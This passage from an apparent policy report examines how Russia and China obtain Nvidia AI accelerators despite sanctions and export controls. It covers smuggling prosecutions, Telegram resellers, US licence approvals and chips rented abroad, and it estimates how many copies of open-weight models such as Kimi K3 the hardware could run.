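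Two of the companies, Luminor and Finnlife, were Finnish. Luminor supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company already under EU sanctions, according to Petryszyn (2026) in *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji*. Petryszyn also reports that Finnlife appears in the papers for another delivery to Mayak, as the forwarder that arranged transport and customs documents for equipment sent from Turkey. Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions and denies the accusation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Finnlife's owner says the goods were not restricted and cleared EU customs lawfully.

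Most of the sellers appear in the records only once. Nearly 80 have been on US or EU sanctions lists, but listing a company achieves little if it has already made its only delivery. The average seller sold about $360,000 of goods, slightly more than the price of one server with eight H100s. Investigators therefore have to find hundreds of small traders, and new ones can replace any they shut down.

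### How many servers could $108 million buy?

A large purchase in 2024 gives a price per server. Kryzhnyi (2024), in *Russia finds way to buy sanctioned Nvidia AI chips*, relays a Bloomberg finding that an Indian company, Shreya Life Sciences, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year. The shipments were worth about $300 million:

$300 million ÷ 1,111 ≈ $270,000 per server

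An XE9680 holds eight accelerators. If the whole of Yle's total had gone on servers at this price, Russia could have bought:

$108 million ÷ $270,000 = 400 servers, or 3,200 accelerators

Newer servers cost more. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* that Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, which includes the B200 and B300, reached $1.1 million on China's black market in June 2026, double its original price. That is presumably the price of an eight-chip server. Russian buyers would probably pay at least as much, since the goods often pass through China first.

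The table shows how many servers different shares of the $108 million could buy, and how many copies of Kimi K3 those servers could hold. One copy takes four H100 servers or one B300 server.

| Share of the total spent on servers | H100 servers at $270,000 | Copies of K3 | B300 servers at $1.1 million | Copies of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 400 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| A quarter | 100 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
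| A tenth | 40 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Four of the older H100 servers cost about as much as one of the newer servers, though the comparison is rough because the prices come from different years and countries. It still suggests that a Russian office doesn't need the newest chips to run K3, provided it can link four H100 servers properly.

Data-centre accelerators certainly make up well below 100 per cent of the total Yle reported. That total covers Nvidia products of every kind, including gaming cards, workstation cards and the small Jetson computers that Ukraine has found in Russian drones. A Jetson costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and cannot hold a large model. Yle's total doesn't separate these products from data-centre accelerators, so it can't show how many servers Russia bought.

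But even a small share would be enough for some uses. The ministry with 10 million documents a day needs 8 to 14 B300 servers to run K3, depending on how much the model writes about each document. At the black-market price, those servers would cost about $9 million to $15 million.

### Why Russia may have more servers than that

The goods that Yle counted amount to at most 400 servers, but Russia has probably imported more. The Indian shipments alone were worth nearly three times Yle's total. The most likely explanation is that Yle's count leaves out many complete machines, because Yle looked for Nvidia products and a customs form may describe an XE9680 simply as a Dell server.

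TechSpot reports that 998 of the Indian company's 1,111 servers contained H100s. At eight per server, that is 7,984 chips, enough for about 250 copies of K3. They could also have trained GigaChat 4, the largest model Sber has published, in about 18 days, based on an estimated 3.4 million H100-hours of training. The exports were legal under Indian law. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* notes that the servers went to two Russian trading companies, so the shipping records don't show which organizations now use them.

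Customs records can also miss goods that importers describe vaguely or don't declare. According to TechSpot, Russian customs figures showed a 95 per cent fall in imports of Intel processors in 2024. Yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 per cent more than in 2023. One industry executive suggested that the wording of import papers explains part of the difference. If importers describe accelerators in the same way, Yle's figure is also too low.

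Nvidia products are a small part of Russia's trade in restricted goods. Tom's Hardware's *$4 billion in restricted US chips flowed to Russia* summarizes a New York Times investigation of nearly 800,000 shipments between 2022 and 2024, in which more than 6,000 companies sent Russia restricted goods worth almost $4 billion. The average shipment was worth about $5,000. An eight-chip server costs more than fifty times as much but can still be shipped as a single item on a pallet.

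### Servers for sale on Telegram

Resellers openly advertise restricted chips to Russian buyers. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published by the research company WireScreen in November 2026, identified several Chinese companies that do so on public Telegram channels. Its main example is Runli Tech, a company from the southern Chinese city of Foshan. Runli Tech started a Russian-language channel in July 2023 and has posted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips since November 2025.

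| Date in 2026 | Advertised hardware | Total accelerator memory | What it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | One server with eight B300s | 2.3 TB | One copy of Kimi K3 |
| 12 October | 80 servers with B300s | 184 TB | 80 copies of Kimi K3 |
| 12 October | Two servers with eight H200s each | 2.256 TB | One copy of Kimi K3 across both, or a copy of Kimi K2.6 on each |

The 80 servers would contain 640 B300s, assuming eight chips in each. Running K3, they could process about 60 to 100 million documents a day at the speeds used for the ministry, or serve about 640 coding agents. They could fully fine-tune K3 or train a model like GigaChat 4 from scratch in about three months. The servers would cost $88 million at $1.1 million each, about four-fifths of Yle's total.

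The two H200 servers would suit a single office. Each has 1.128 terabytes of accelerator memory, so running K3 would require both servers and a fast link between them. Without that link, the office could run the older Kimi K2.6 on each server. One server running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could process about two million 2,000-token documents a day with K2.6. The office could also fully fine-tune a model the size of T-Pro 2.0 on either server.

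An advertisement doesn't prove that a reseller delivered any servers. A reseller can advertise machines it doesn't own and look for a supplier once a customer pays, and several resellers can offer the same stock. Runli Tech wrote that the 80 servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia "or any other country by agreement", so it had apparently not yet found a buyer. The company declined to comment to WireScreen.

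WireScreen found trade data showing that Runli Tech has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. Runli offered to import the H200 servers officially, with value-added tax paid and full customs documents. Servers sold that way would appear in Russian customs records, though perhaps as Lenovo servers, the brand advertised.

Bloomberg had already found in 2024 that Malaysia was the main source of the servers that reached Russia through India. WireScreen notes that dealers can legally resell advanced chips to countries not under an export ban. A seller in Malaysia may therefore believe, or claim to believe, that a server's final destination is Hong Kong or India.

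### Supply in late 2026

Russia's imports of AI servers had probably shrunk well before November 2026. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, they fell from thousands a year in 2024 to only dozens by 2026. If the 2026 figure is right, the 80 machines Runli Tech offered would be comparable to a full year of Russian imports, which is a reason to doubt either the offer or the figure.

Several changes in November made the trade harder. The new US rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia. On the day it took effect, Runli Tech warned its Russian customers that having chips in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". US law already prohibited sending those chips on to Russia, so the rule mainly makes it harder for resellers to get them in Malaysia.

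Nvidia has tightened its own checks too. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks* relays a Nikkei Asia report that the company told its suppliers in late November to stop all server shipments. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States must prove where their rented accelerators are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Neither step specifically targets Russia, but the halt could reduce the supply of new servers to divert, and the location checks could expose a cloud company that had resold its machines.

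The evidence that deliveries to Russia stopped is weaker. RBC-Ukraine repeats a claim by Gamers Nexus, a website and YouTube channel about computer hardware, that Chinese intermediaries ran out of H100s and H200s in November and tried to order more from an American company, which refused. Gamers Nexus is the only source for this claim. Even if deliveries stopped completely, Russia would still have the servers it already received.

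### Which models Russian cloud companies sell

Many Russian businesses use open-weight models. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* cites figures for the first half of 2026 that Yandex gave the newspaper Kommersant about AI Studio, Yandex's platform for business customers.

| Model family | Share of tokens on Yandex AI Studio |
|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | 54% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 21.2% |
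| DeepSeek | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 7.5% |
| Others | about 4% |

Open-weight models from other companies thus handled at least 42 per cent of the tokens. The share that depends on open weights may be larger. Yandex built its Alice AI model on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, so if the first row includes Alice AI, part of that row's 54 per cent also depends on open weights.

GPT-OSS is the clearest example of how companies can use open weights to get around a developer's block. OpenAI blocks API traffic from Russia, but Yandex can offer GPT-OSS to its customers without OpenAI's help because the weights are public.

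It is less certain whose chips run the Chinese models. A platform can run the weights itself or pass requests to the developer's service in China. Companies in the Russian market told Kommersant that Chinese models are popular partly because they are easier to pay for. Downloaded weights are usually free, so this suggests that some Russian customers pay for hosted services abroad. If a Chinese data centre processes the requests, Russian use of these models is not evidence that Russia has enough accelerators of its own.

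Growth has been fast on other platforms too. On MWS Cloud, which belongs to the mobile operator MTS, use of Chinese models in the first half of 2026 was 11 times as high as in all of 2025, so average monthly use rose about 22-fold. Cloud.ru, a former part of Sber's group, reported that total token use grew 18-fold in less than eight months and that Chinese models made up much of the demand. None of the companies gave the number of tokens, so the growth could have started from a very small base.

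### How large are these models?

Yandex named the model families but not the model sizes, which determine what hardware is needed. Qwen models range from less than a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, to hundreds of billions. The two GPT-OSS models that OpenAI released in August 2025 have about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, and the larger one fits on a single 80 GB accelerator. The full DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight H100s. DeepSeek has also published much smaller models.

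Token shares also understate larger models' share of the computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and the larger GPT-OSS model has about 5 billion. If Yandex served those two versions, DeepSeek would need about 13 times as much computation as GPT-OSS to process less than twice as many tokens.

The best clue to the size of the models run in Russia comes from MWS Cloud, whose most popular Chinese models were Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi, in that order. Moonshot's main models have had at least a trillion parameters since Kimi K2 in 2025. If MWS Cloud runs one of them itself, it needs something like a server with eight H200s for each copy. That would show that a Russian company can load a trillion-parameter model and sell access to it, though it could do this with only one such server.

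### How many chips Russia has

There is no public count of the accelerators in Russia. The best-known estimate covers only Sber. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) quotes an anonymous expert with inside knowledge of the company, who said it had accumulated about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which published the article, could not confirm the number, and the expert did not specify the types of GPU.

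If all 9,000 chips were H100s, they could hold about 280 copies of Kimi K3, or complete GigaChat 4's estimated training in 16 days. If they were A100s, the previous generation, the training would take about 50 days, because an A100 has roughly a third of the H100's speed at 16-bit precision.

GigaChat 4 makes the estimate more believable. If Sber reached its training target, it needed the equivalent of about 1,400 H100s for 100 days, and it must also have had chips for customers and experiments. The Indian shipments show that Russia could obtain nearly 8,000 H100s within five months of 2024. But some of those servers may have gone to Sber, so adding the two numbers could count the same chips twice.

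A stock of 9,000 GPUs is small by international standards. Dobrynin notes that Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024 alone, more than 50 times as many as Sber had reportedly gathered in three years. Russian owners also have trouble replacing chips that fail, because Nvidia doesn't honour warranties on hardware imported into Russia. The stock will shrink as it ages unless new chips keep arriving.

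Smaller companies tend to use much weaker hardware. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that Nvidia's A4000 was the most widely used card among Russian companies in a survey. The A4000 is a workstation card from 2021 with 16 GB of memory. It falls well below the performance limit in the US accelerator rules, although the wider sanctions on Russia still restrict it. At 8 bits per parameter, it could hold T-lite, T-Bank's 7.6-billion-parameter model, and generate text at up to about 60 tokens a second:

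448 GB per second ÷ 7.6 GB per token ≈ 59 tokens per second

That is plenty for a customer service assistant, but Kimi K3's weights would fill 98 of these cards. Companies also use the cards for image recognition and fraud detection, which often need no language model, so the survey is only a rough guide to how Russian companies run language models.

### Have the sanctions failed?

Some evidence supports the view that the sanctions have failed. Russian customers can use Qwen, DeepSeek and even an American open model on cloud platforms as an ordinary commercial service. Despite the sanctions, T-Bank fine-tuned T-Pro on H100s and Sber trained GigaChat 4. According to bne IntelliNews, Russian companies used about six times as much rented GPU capacity in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier.

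The opposite view is that the sanctions still limit Russia because it has few chips and pays more for them. Dobrynin reported in early 2025 that Chinese and Indian companies were wary of selling to Russia for fear of sanctions, and that unofficial imports through countries such as Kazakhstan were slow and small. The fall from thousands of servers a year to dozens fits this view, if the figures are right.

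The two views are compatible. Sanctions have not stopped Russian companies from running open models and selling access to them, which takes only a few servers, but the sanctions probably still limit large-scale training and inference.

The higher price matters less than it might seem. Suppose a Russian company pays $1.1 million for a B300 server and uses it continuously for four years:

$1.1 million ÷ (8 chips × 35,040 hours) ≈ $3.90 per chip-hour

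If each chip processes 4,550 input tokens a second, SGLang's best measured speed for K3, the hardware costs about 24 cents per million tokens, compared with about 12 cents at the original price and the $3 Moonshot charges. Electricity, staff and idle time would raise the Russian company's costs, and if the server were busy only a tenth of the time, the hardware alone would cost $2.40 per million tokens. Still, a doubled price would not by itself make self-hosting uneconomic. A shortage does more harm when a buyer can't get servers at any reasonable price or has to wait months for them.

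The growth in rented capacity is hard to reconcile with a sharp fall in imports. Cloud companies may have spent 2026 deploying servers from 2024, or they may have added weaker cards like the A4000 or Chinese accelerators. Imports may also have continued without being recorded. Rental prices and waiting times in Russia would help settle the question. If a rented H100 cost about the same in Moscow as in London and was available immediately, the sanctions would be having little effect on inference.

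A third explanation for Russia's weakness in AI is its political and legal institutions. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the concentration of political power, and notes that successful Russian-founded technology companies now operate abroad. By this account, Russia would still lag if it could buy accelerators freely. The emigration of skilled workers supports part of the argument. Dobrynin cites a Russian minister as saying that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's technology workforce, left in 2022.

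But some of those people left because of the war, which also brought the sanctions, so the effects are hard to separate. Kiselev's argument is most convincing as an explanation of why there is no Russian OpenAI. It applies less to open-weight models, which let a country with weak institutions use technology that others have developed. To run them, Russia mainly needs chips, electricity and fairly few engineers.

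### State and military use

Most of the evidence about open models in Russia concerns businesses, and the token shares from Yandex do not separate government customers from private ones. Government bodies do appear to use large language models, since Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Sber trained GigaChat 4 itself, but government bodies that use it still need imported accelerators to run it.

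The military evidence mainly concerns small chips. Ukraine's military intelligence agency keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. According to TechSpot, the database lists an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in an S-71M cruise missile, and investigators dated the part to March 2025. Jetson Orins have also turned up in a V2U drone and in the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed. Nvidia describes them as consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, and says it will cut off any distributor that violates export controls.

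These modules probably process camera images so that a weapon can navigate or recognize a target, which requires a small, fast model on the weapon itself rather than a large one like Kimi K3. The finds prove that Nvidia hardware reaches the Russian military, but not that the military uses large language models.

WireScreen's findings suggest possible uses for the chips outside weapons. It says Russia uses advanced chips mainly to support its defence industry. In July 2026 Runli Tech advertised rugged laptops with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics for "military and special projects". Such a laptop could run a model the size of T-lite offline, which would be useful for translation or summarizing messages in the field. The advertisement doesn't mention language models, however, and is not evidence that any Russian unit bought the laptops.

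Military use of a large model could easily go unnoticed. An intelligence office that wanted to translate and sort intercepted messages could start with one server of eight H200s and a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.6. The tokens it processed would not appear in any cloud platform's usage figures, and customs records might show a single Lenovo or Dell server going to a trading company.

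## China: licensed, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips

China has far more accelerators than Russia. Chinese companies buy some Nvidia chips under US licences, get others through smugglers, and rent many more from data centres abroad.

### Licensed H200s: many approvals, few deliveries

The United States barred sales of Nvidia's H200 to China until December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved customers could buy it. Licence records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them on 19 November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and BIS had approved about 879,000, or 26 per cent. At 16 chips per copy, that many H200s could run about 55,000 copies of Kimi K3.

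EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

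Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

Deliveries were much smaller. BIS's tables, dated 11 May, mark every approved sale as "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August.

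By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. A Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), put the number waiting in Hong Kong in early November at about 600,000. Hong Kong cannot power them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 600,000 would need 840 megawatts.

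The stockpile figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Distributors may hold chips that Nvidia has not yet counted as sold, some chips may have come by other routes, or Reuters' two unnamed sources may have overstated the number.

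On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and left them out of its forecast. It can afford to stop these sales because the $2.4 billion was only about 2 per cent of its reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

### Approved buyers with empty offices

The New York Times visited some of the approved companies, including New Matrix, a 17-month-old firm that BIS had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes the firm's listed address in Beijing as an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The property managers had no record of the company. Corporate records connect two of its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that has been on BIS's Entity List since 2024. Companies on that list need a licence to receive US goods and are usually refused one.

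The newspaper had already found an apparently unused office at a second approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List. Other approved companies had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. In all, about two dozen firms had permission to buy or handle H200s.

An empty office doesn't prove that a company diverts chips, since a new firm may work elsewhere. But the January 2026 terms rely on the buyer to do much of the checking, and that is little use if BIS doesn't know who the buyer is. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was checking compliance properly. BIS told the Times that it reviews every application for national security risks.

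### Three smuggling prosecutions

Three US federal cases show how the illegal trade works at different sizes.

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with illegally exporting chips through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never handled any property. According to the indictment, the company bought the chips from a dealer in Alabama, and the group falsified the export papers and sent them through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments took 400 of Nvidia's older A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more shipments, which contained ten servers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The group had received about $3.9 million from China.

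In a much larger case in Texas, a businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $34,000 per chip, the price Russian buyers paid in the Indian shipments of 2024, $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips, enough to run nearly 150 copies of Kimi K3 if they were all H100s. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and that the export papers listed the chips as ordinary computer parts. The Justice Department announced these cases on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced the legal sale of H200s.

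In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other people. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers since 2024, supposedly for its own use, and that the defendants had many of them shipped to China in unmarked boxes. About $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The prosecutors also alleged that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

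### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers can only infer the total from court cases, resellers' claims and gaps in trade data.

Patel, Doug and colleagues estimate 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, which would be about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, counting servers and cooling, or 750,000 B300s at 2 kilowatts each. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips themselves, the number of chips would be higher.

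Even the lowest estimate, ten thousand H100s, would be enough to run about 310 copies of K3. Smugglers could therefore equip several government agencies with a small fraction of the chips they probably moved in 2024.

Prices suggest that buyers still wanted more chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million), compared with the $1.1 million reported in June. Beijing's import limits probably raised the H200 price more than US controls did, because hundreds of thousands of H200s with US approval were sitting in Hong Kong while the price rose. This reasoning doesn't apply to Blackwell, because the United States still refuses to license Blackwell data-centre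 chips for China.

Some sales are public. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university published a procurement result for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each.

### Chips rented abroad

No full count exists of the chips Chinese companies rented abroad before the November 2026 rule, but the press described several large arrangements. The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 in Malaysia. The Financial Times reported that Tencent had access to about 15,000 through a Japanese company.

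The next table compares these arrangements with the new threshold of 12 million TPP, counting every chip as a B200. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 fit below the threshold.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 7 | 140 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | 45 | 940 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 | 108 | 2,250 |

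Together these three arrangements involve about 53,000 chips, whose combined TPP is roughly six times that of the first 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent imported. Renting was therefore probably a more important legal source of advanced Nvidia computing power than licensed imports in 2026, at least if ByteDance's plan went ahead.

The United States can cut off access to rented chips more easily than to smuggled ones, because the owner of the data centre usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia and the chips are in a building that officials can visit.

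### What does scarcity limit?

China has much less AI computing power than the United States, but much more than a government agency would need. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, though its data covered only a minority of AI clusters.

China's stock of Nvidia's H20 chips shows how large that 15 per cent is. Somala's *Ban the H20* cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Each has 96 GB of memory. Sixteen H20s are 25 GB short of holding K3's weights, so a copy would need 24 or, in a more usual layout, 32. At 32 chips per copy, a million H20s could hold about 31,000 copies.

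The H20's weak arithmetic raises the number that a busy agency needs. For the ministry with 10 million documents a day, at 40 per cent of the chip's peak of 148 trillion operations a second:

4.8 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 1.48 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 810 H20s

That is less than 0.1 per cent of a million. If each of the 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland ran such a ministry, they would need about 25,000 H20s in total, or 2.5 per cent of the million.

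Serving the public takes much more. Suppose 500 million people use an assistant based on K3 every day, and it processes 10,000 tokens for each of them, including its own reasoning:

500 million × 10,000 × 2 × 104 billion ÷ 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

An H200 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the service needs 30,000 of them on average. If demand at the busiest hour is three times the average, it needs 90,000. The table compares these chip counts with those for other jobs and with the reported stockpile in Hong Kong.

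| Job | H200s needed | Share of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 16 | 0.003% |
| K3 reading 10 million documents a day | 120 | 0.02% |
| Full fine-tuning of K3 | 320 | 0.05% |
| Training a model of K3's size on 36 trillion tokens in 100 days | 6,500 | 1% |
| K3 serving 500 million people a day, with peaks | 90,000 | 15% |
| A training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | 290,000 | 48% |

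These figures are too low for work that generates a lot of text. Somala notes that chips typically use only about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens. At that rate, the public assistant would need up to 360,000 H200s. The training figures cover only the final run, but a developer also needs chips for experiments and failed attempts.

Chip scarcity therefore hardly affects whether a Chinese state agency can load, run or adapt an existing open model. The chips are already in the country, an agency needs few of them, and the government could order a company to give it priority. Somala adds that many of China's clusters are collections of unconnected chips spread over several sites, which is enough to run separate copies of a finished model.

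Chinese developers are affected much more, because training and public services compete for the same chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its rented chips entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times. Such a delay would eventually make state agencies wait longer for better models.

### The dispute over inference chips

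People who wanted the United States to stay ahead disagreed about the H20. The administration imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to grant licences after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied it.

Somala, writing before the licence requirement, argued that the controls targeted the wrong stage of AI development. They limited chips for training, on the assumption that the biggest training run would produce the best model. But reasoning models improve when they generate more tokens before answering, and their answers can then serve as training data for the next model. Agents also generate tokens continuously. Automated researchers could run more experiments at once with more inference capacity, and each discovery could make the next one easier, so even a small lead in inference could become decisive.

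The H20 suited inference, since by Somala's figures it could generate text about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at low volumes. A ban would also work slowly, because old chips remain useful for inference much longer than for training. Delaying a ban until inference was obviously decisive would therefore let China build up a stock of chips that lasted for years.

Somala's prediction about demand has held up well. AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and a thousand coding agents running K3 would need about a thousand B300s. The H20's advantage is narrower than the argument implies. It generates text quickly for a few users, but the ministry would need 810 H20s to process its documents, compared with 120 H100s.

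The argument is weaker on efficiency. Somala suggested that China could make up for having a fifteenth of America's hardware with models 30 times as efficient, based partly on DeepSeek's R1 costing about 27 times less to run than a comparable OpenAI model. But DeepSeek published its weights and described its methods, so American companies can copy the savings, which would leave China's hardware disadvantage in place.

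Nvidia replied, as it has long argued, that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers, and Huang told Trump that the H20 was inferior to Nvidia's best chips. The company has also denied that its sales strengthen the Chinese army. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology".

In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* found weak assumptions on both sides of the debate over export controls. Supporters assumed that China could not make enough advanced chips of its own. Rhodium, a research firm that studies China's economy, pointed out that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still service machines already in Chinese factories, and that Huawei had had months to stockpile high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it. Opponents argued that DeepSeek's efficient models made large numbers of chips unnecessary.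 Rhodium replied that developers with more chips would use the same methods to build even better models.

Rhodium observed that US officials had largely accepted Nvidia's main point, that controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. They hoped instead to keep Chinese chips from spreading abroad and to widen the US lead with each new generation of American hardware.

The events of 2026 count against Nvidia's argument. The United States approved sales of a chip much better than the H20, but Beijing kept most of these chips out. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the home market by August. Renewed American sales did not stop the Chinese government from promoting substitutes. Nvidia could answer that Beijing had learned from years of restrictions not to depend on American chips before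 the policy changed. That may be right, but it concerns the earlier controls and gives little reason to expect that selling more chips now would slow Chinese chipmakers.

China's limits on H200 purchases also complicate Somala's argument. According to AsiaOne's summary of The Information's July report, Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. If inference chips were China's tightest constraint, Beijing would have a strong reason to let in more H200s for inference. It seems to believe either that Chinese chips can handle most inference or that protecting their makers is worth some lost capacity.

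ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that meets the export rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. If each card has at least 32 GB of memory, as a top gaming card does, 3 million of them could hold about 61,000 copies of K3's weights. These cards are harder to join into one fast machine, but they would work well for smaller models. Restricting one inference chip therefore has little effect if another remains legal, which supports Somala's view that the rules measure the wrong thing.

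Rhodium expected the hardware gap to widen, which looks right so far, judging by the $3 million price of a Blackwell server in China. The gap in models has not clearly widened. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index in autumn 2026, although some of China's progress depended on rented chips that it may now lose.

### Can BIS enforce the rules?

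BIS is a small agency that covers every kind of export control, from machine tools to missile parts. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was about $191 million, less than Nvidia now takes in every four hours. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which many diverted servers pass. The agency has since grown, and told the Times that it had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026 and imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025.

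Even so, the approved sales alone could overwhelm it. The 879,000 chips would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers. If all the chips shipped and 90 officers did nothing but check those servers, each officer would have about 1,200 to check. American officials can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 licences. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that some approvals went ahead despite objections from other agencies. The House committee found that Nvidia's applications included possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

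Diverted chips are hard to trace. A server can pass through four or five companies in as many countries, and each seller may know only the next buyer. Smugglers can remove labels and serial numbers, as they allegedly did in Texas, or show inspectors dummy machines. As in the trade with Russia, new shell companies can replace any that investigators close, and resellers may send chips on to another country.

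Licensed sales make violations harder to prove. When every H200 in mainland China was illegal, finding one was evidence of a violation. Now an investigator who finds one also has to establish whether it was sold under a licence, whether the licensed buyer still controls it, and who uses it. To do that, BIS would need reliable serial numbers and records from the buyer, which a shell company is unlikely to supply.

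## Huawei Ascend: the Chinese substitute and who can get it

Huawei designs its own accelerators, called Ascend, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the processors for the newest ones. A state that could buy enough of them would not need Nvidia chips or smugglers. Ascend chips can already run Kimi K3. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Chinese companies are competing to buy Huawei's.

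### The Ascend chips of 2026

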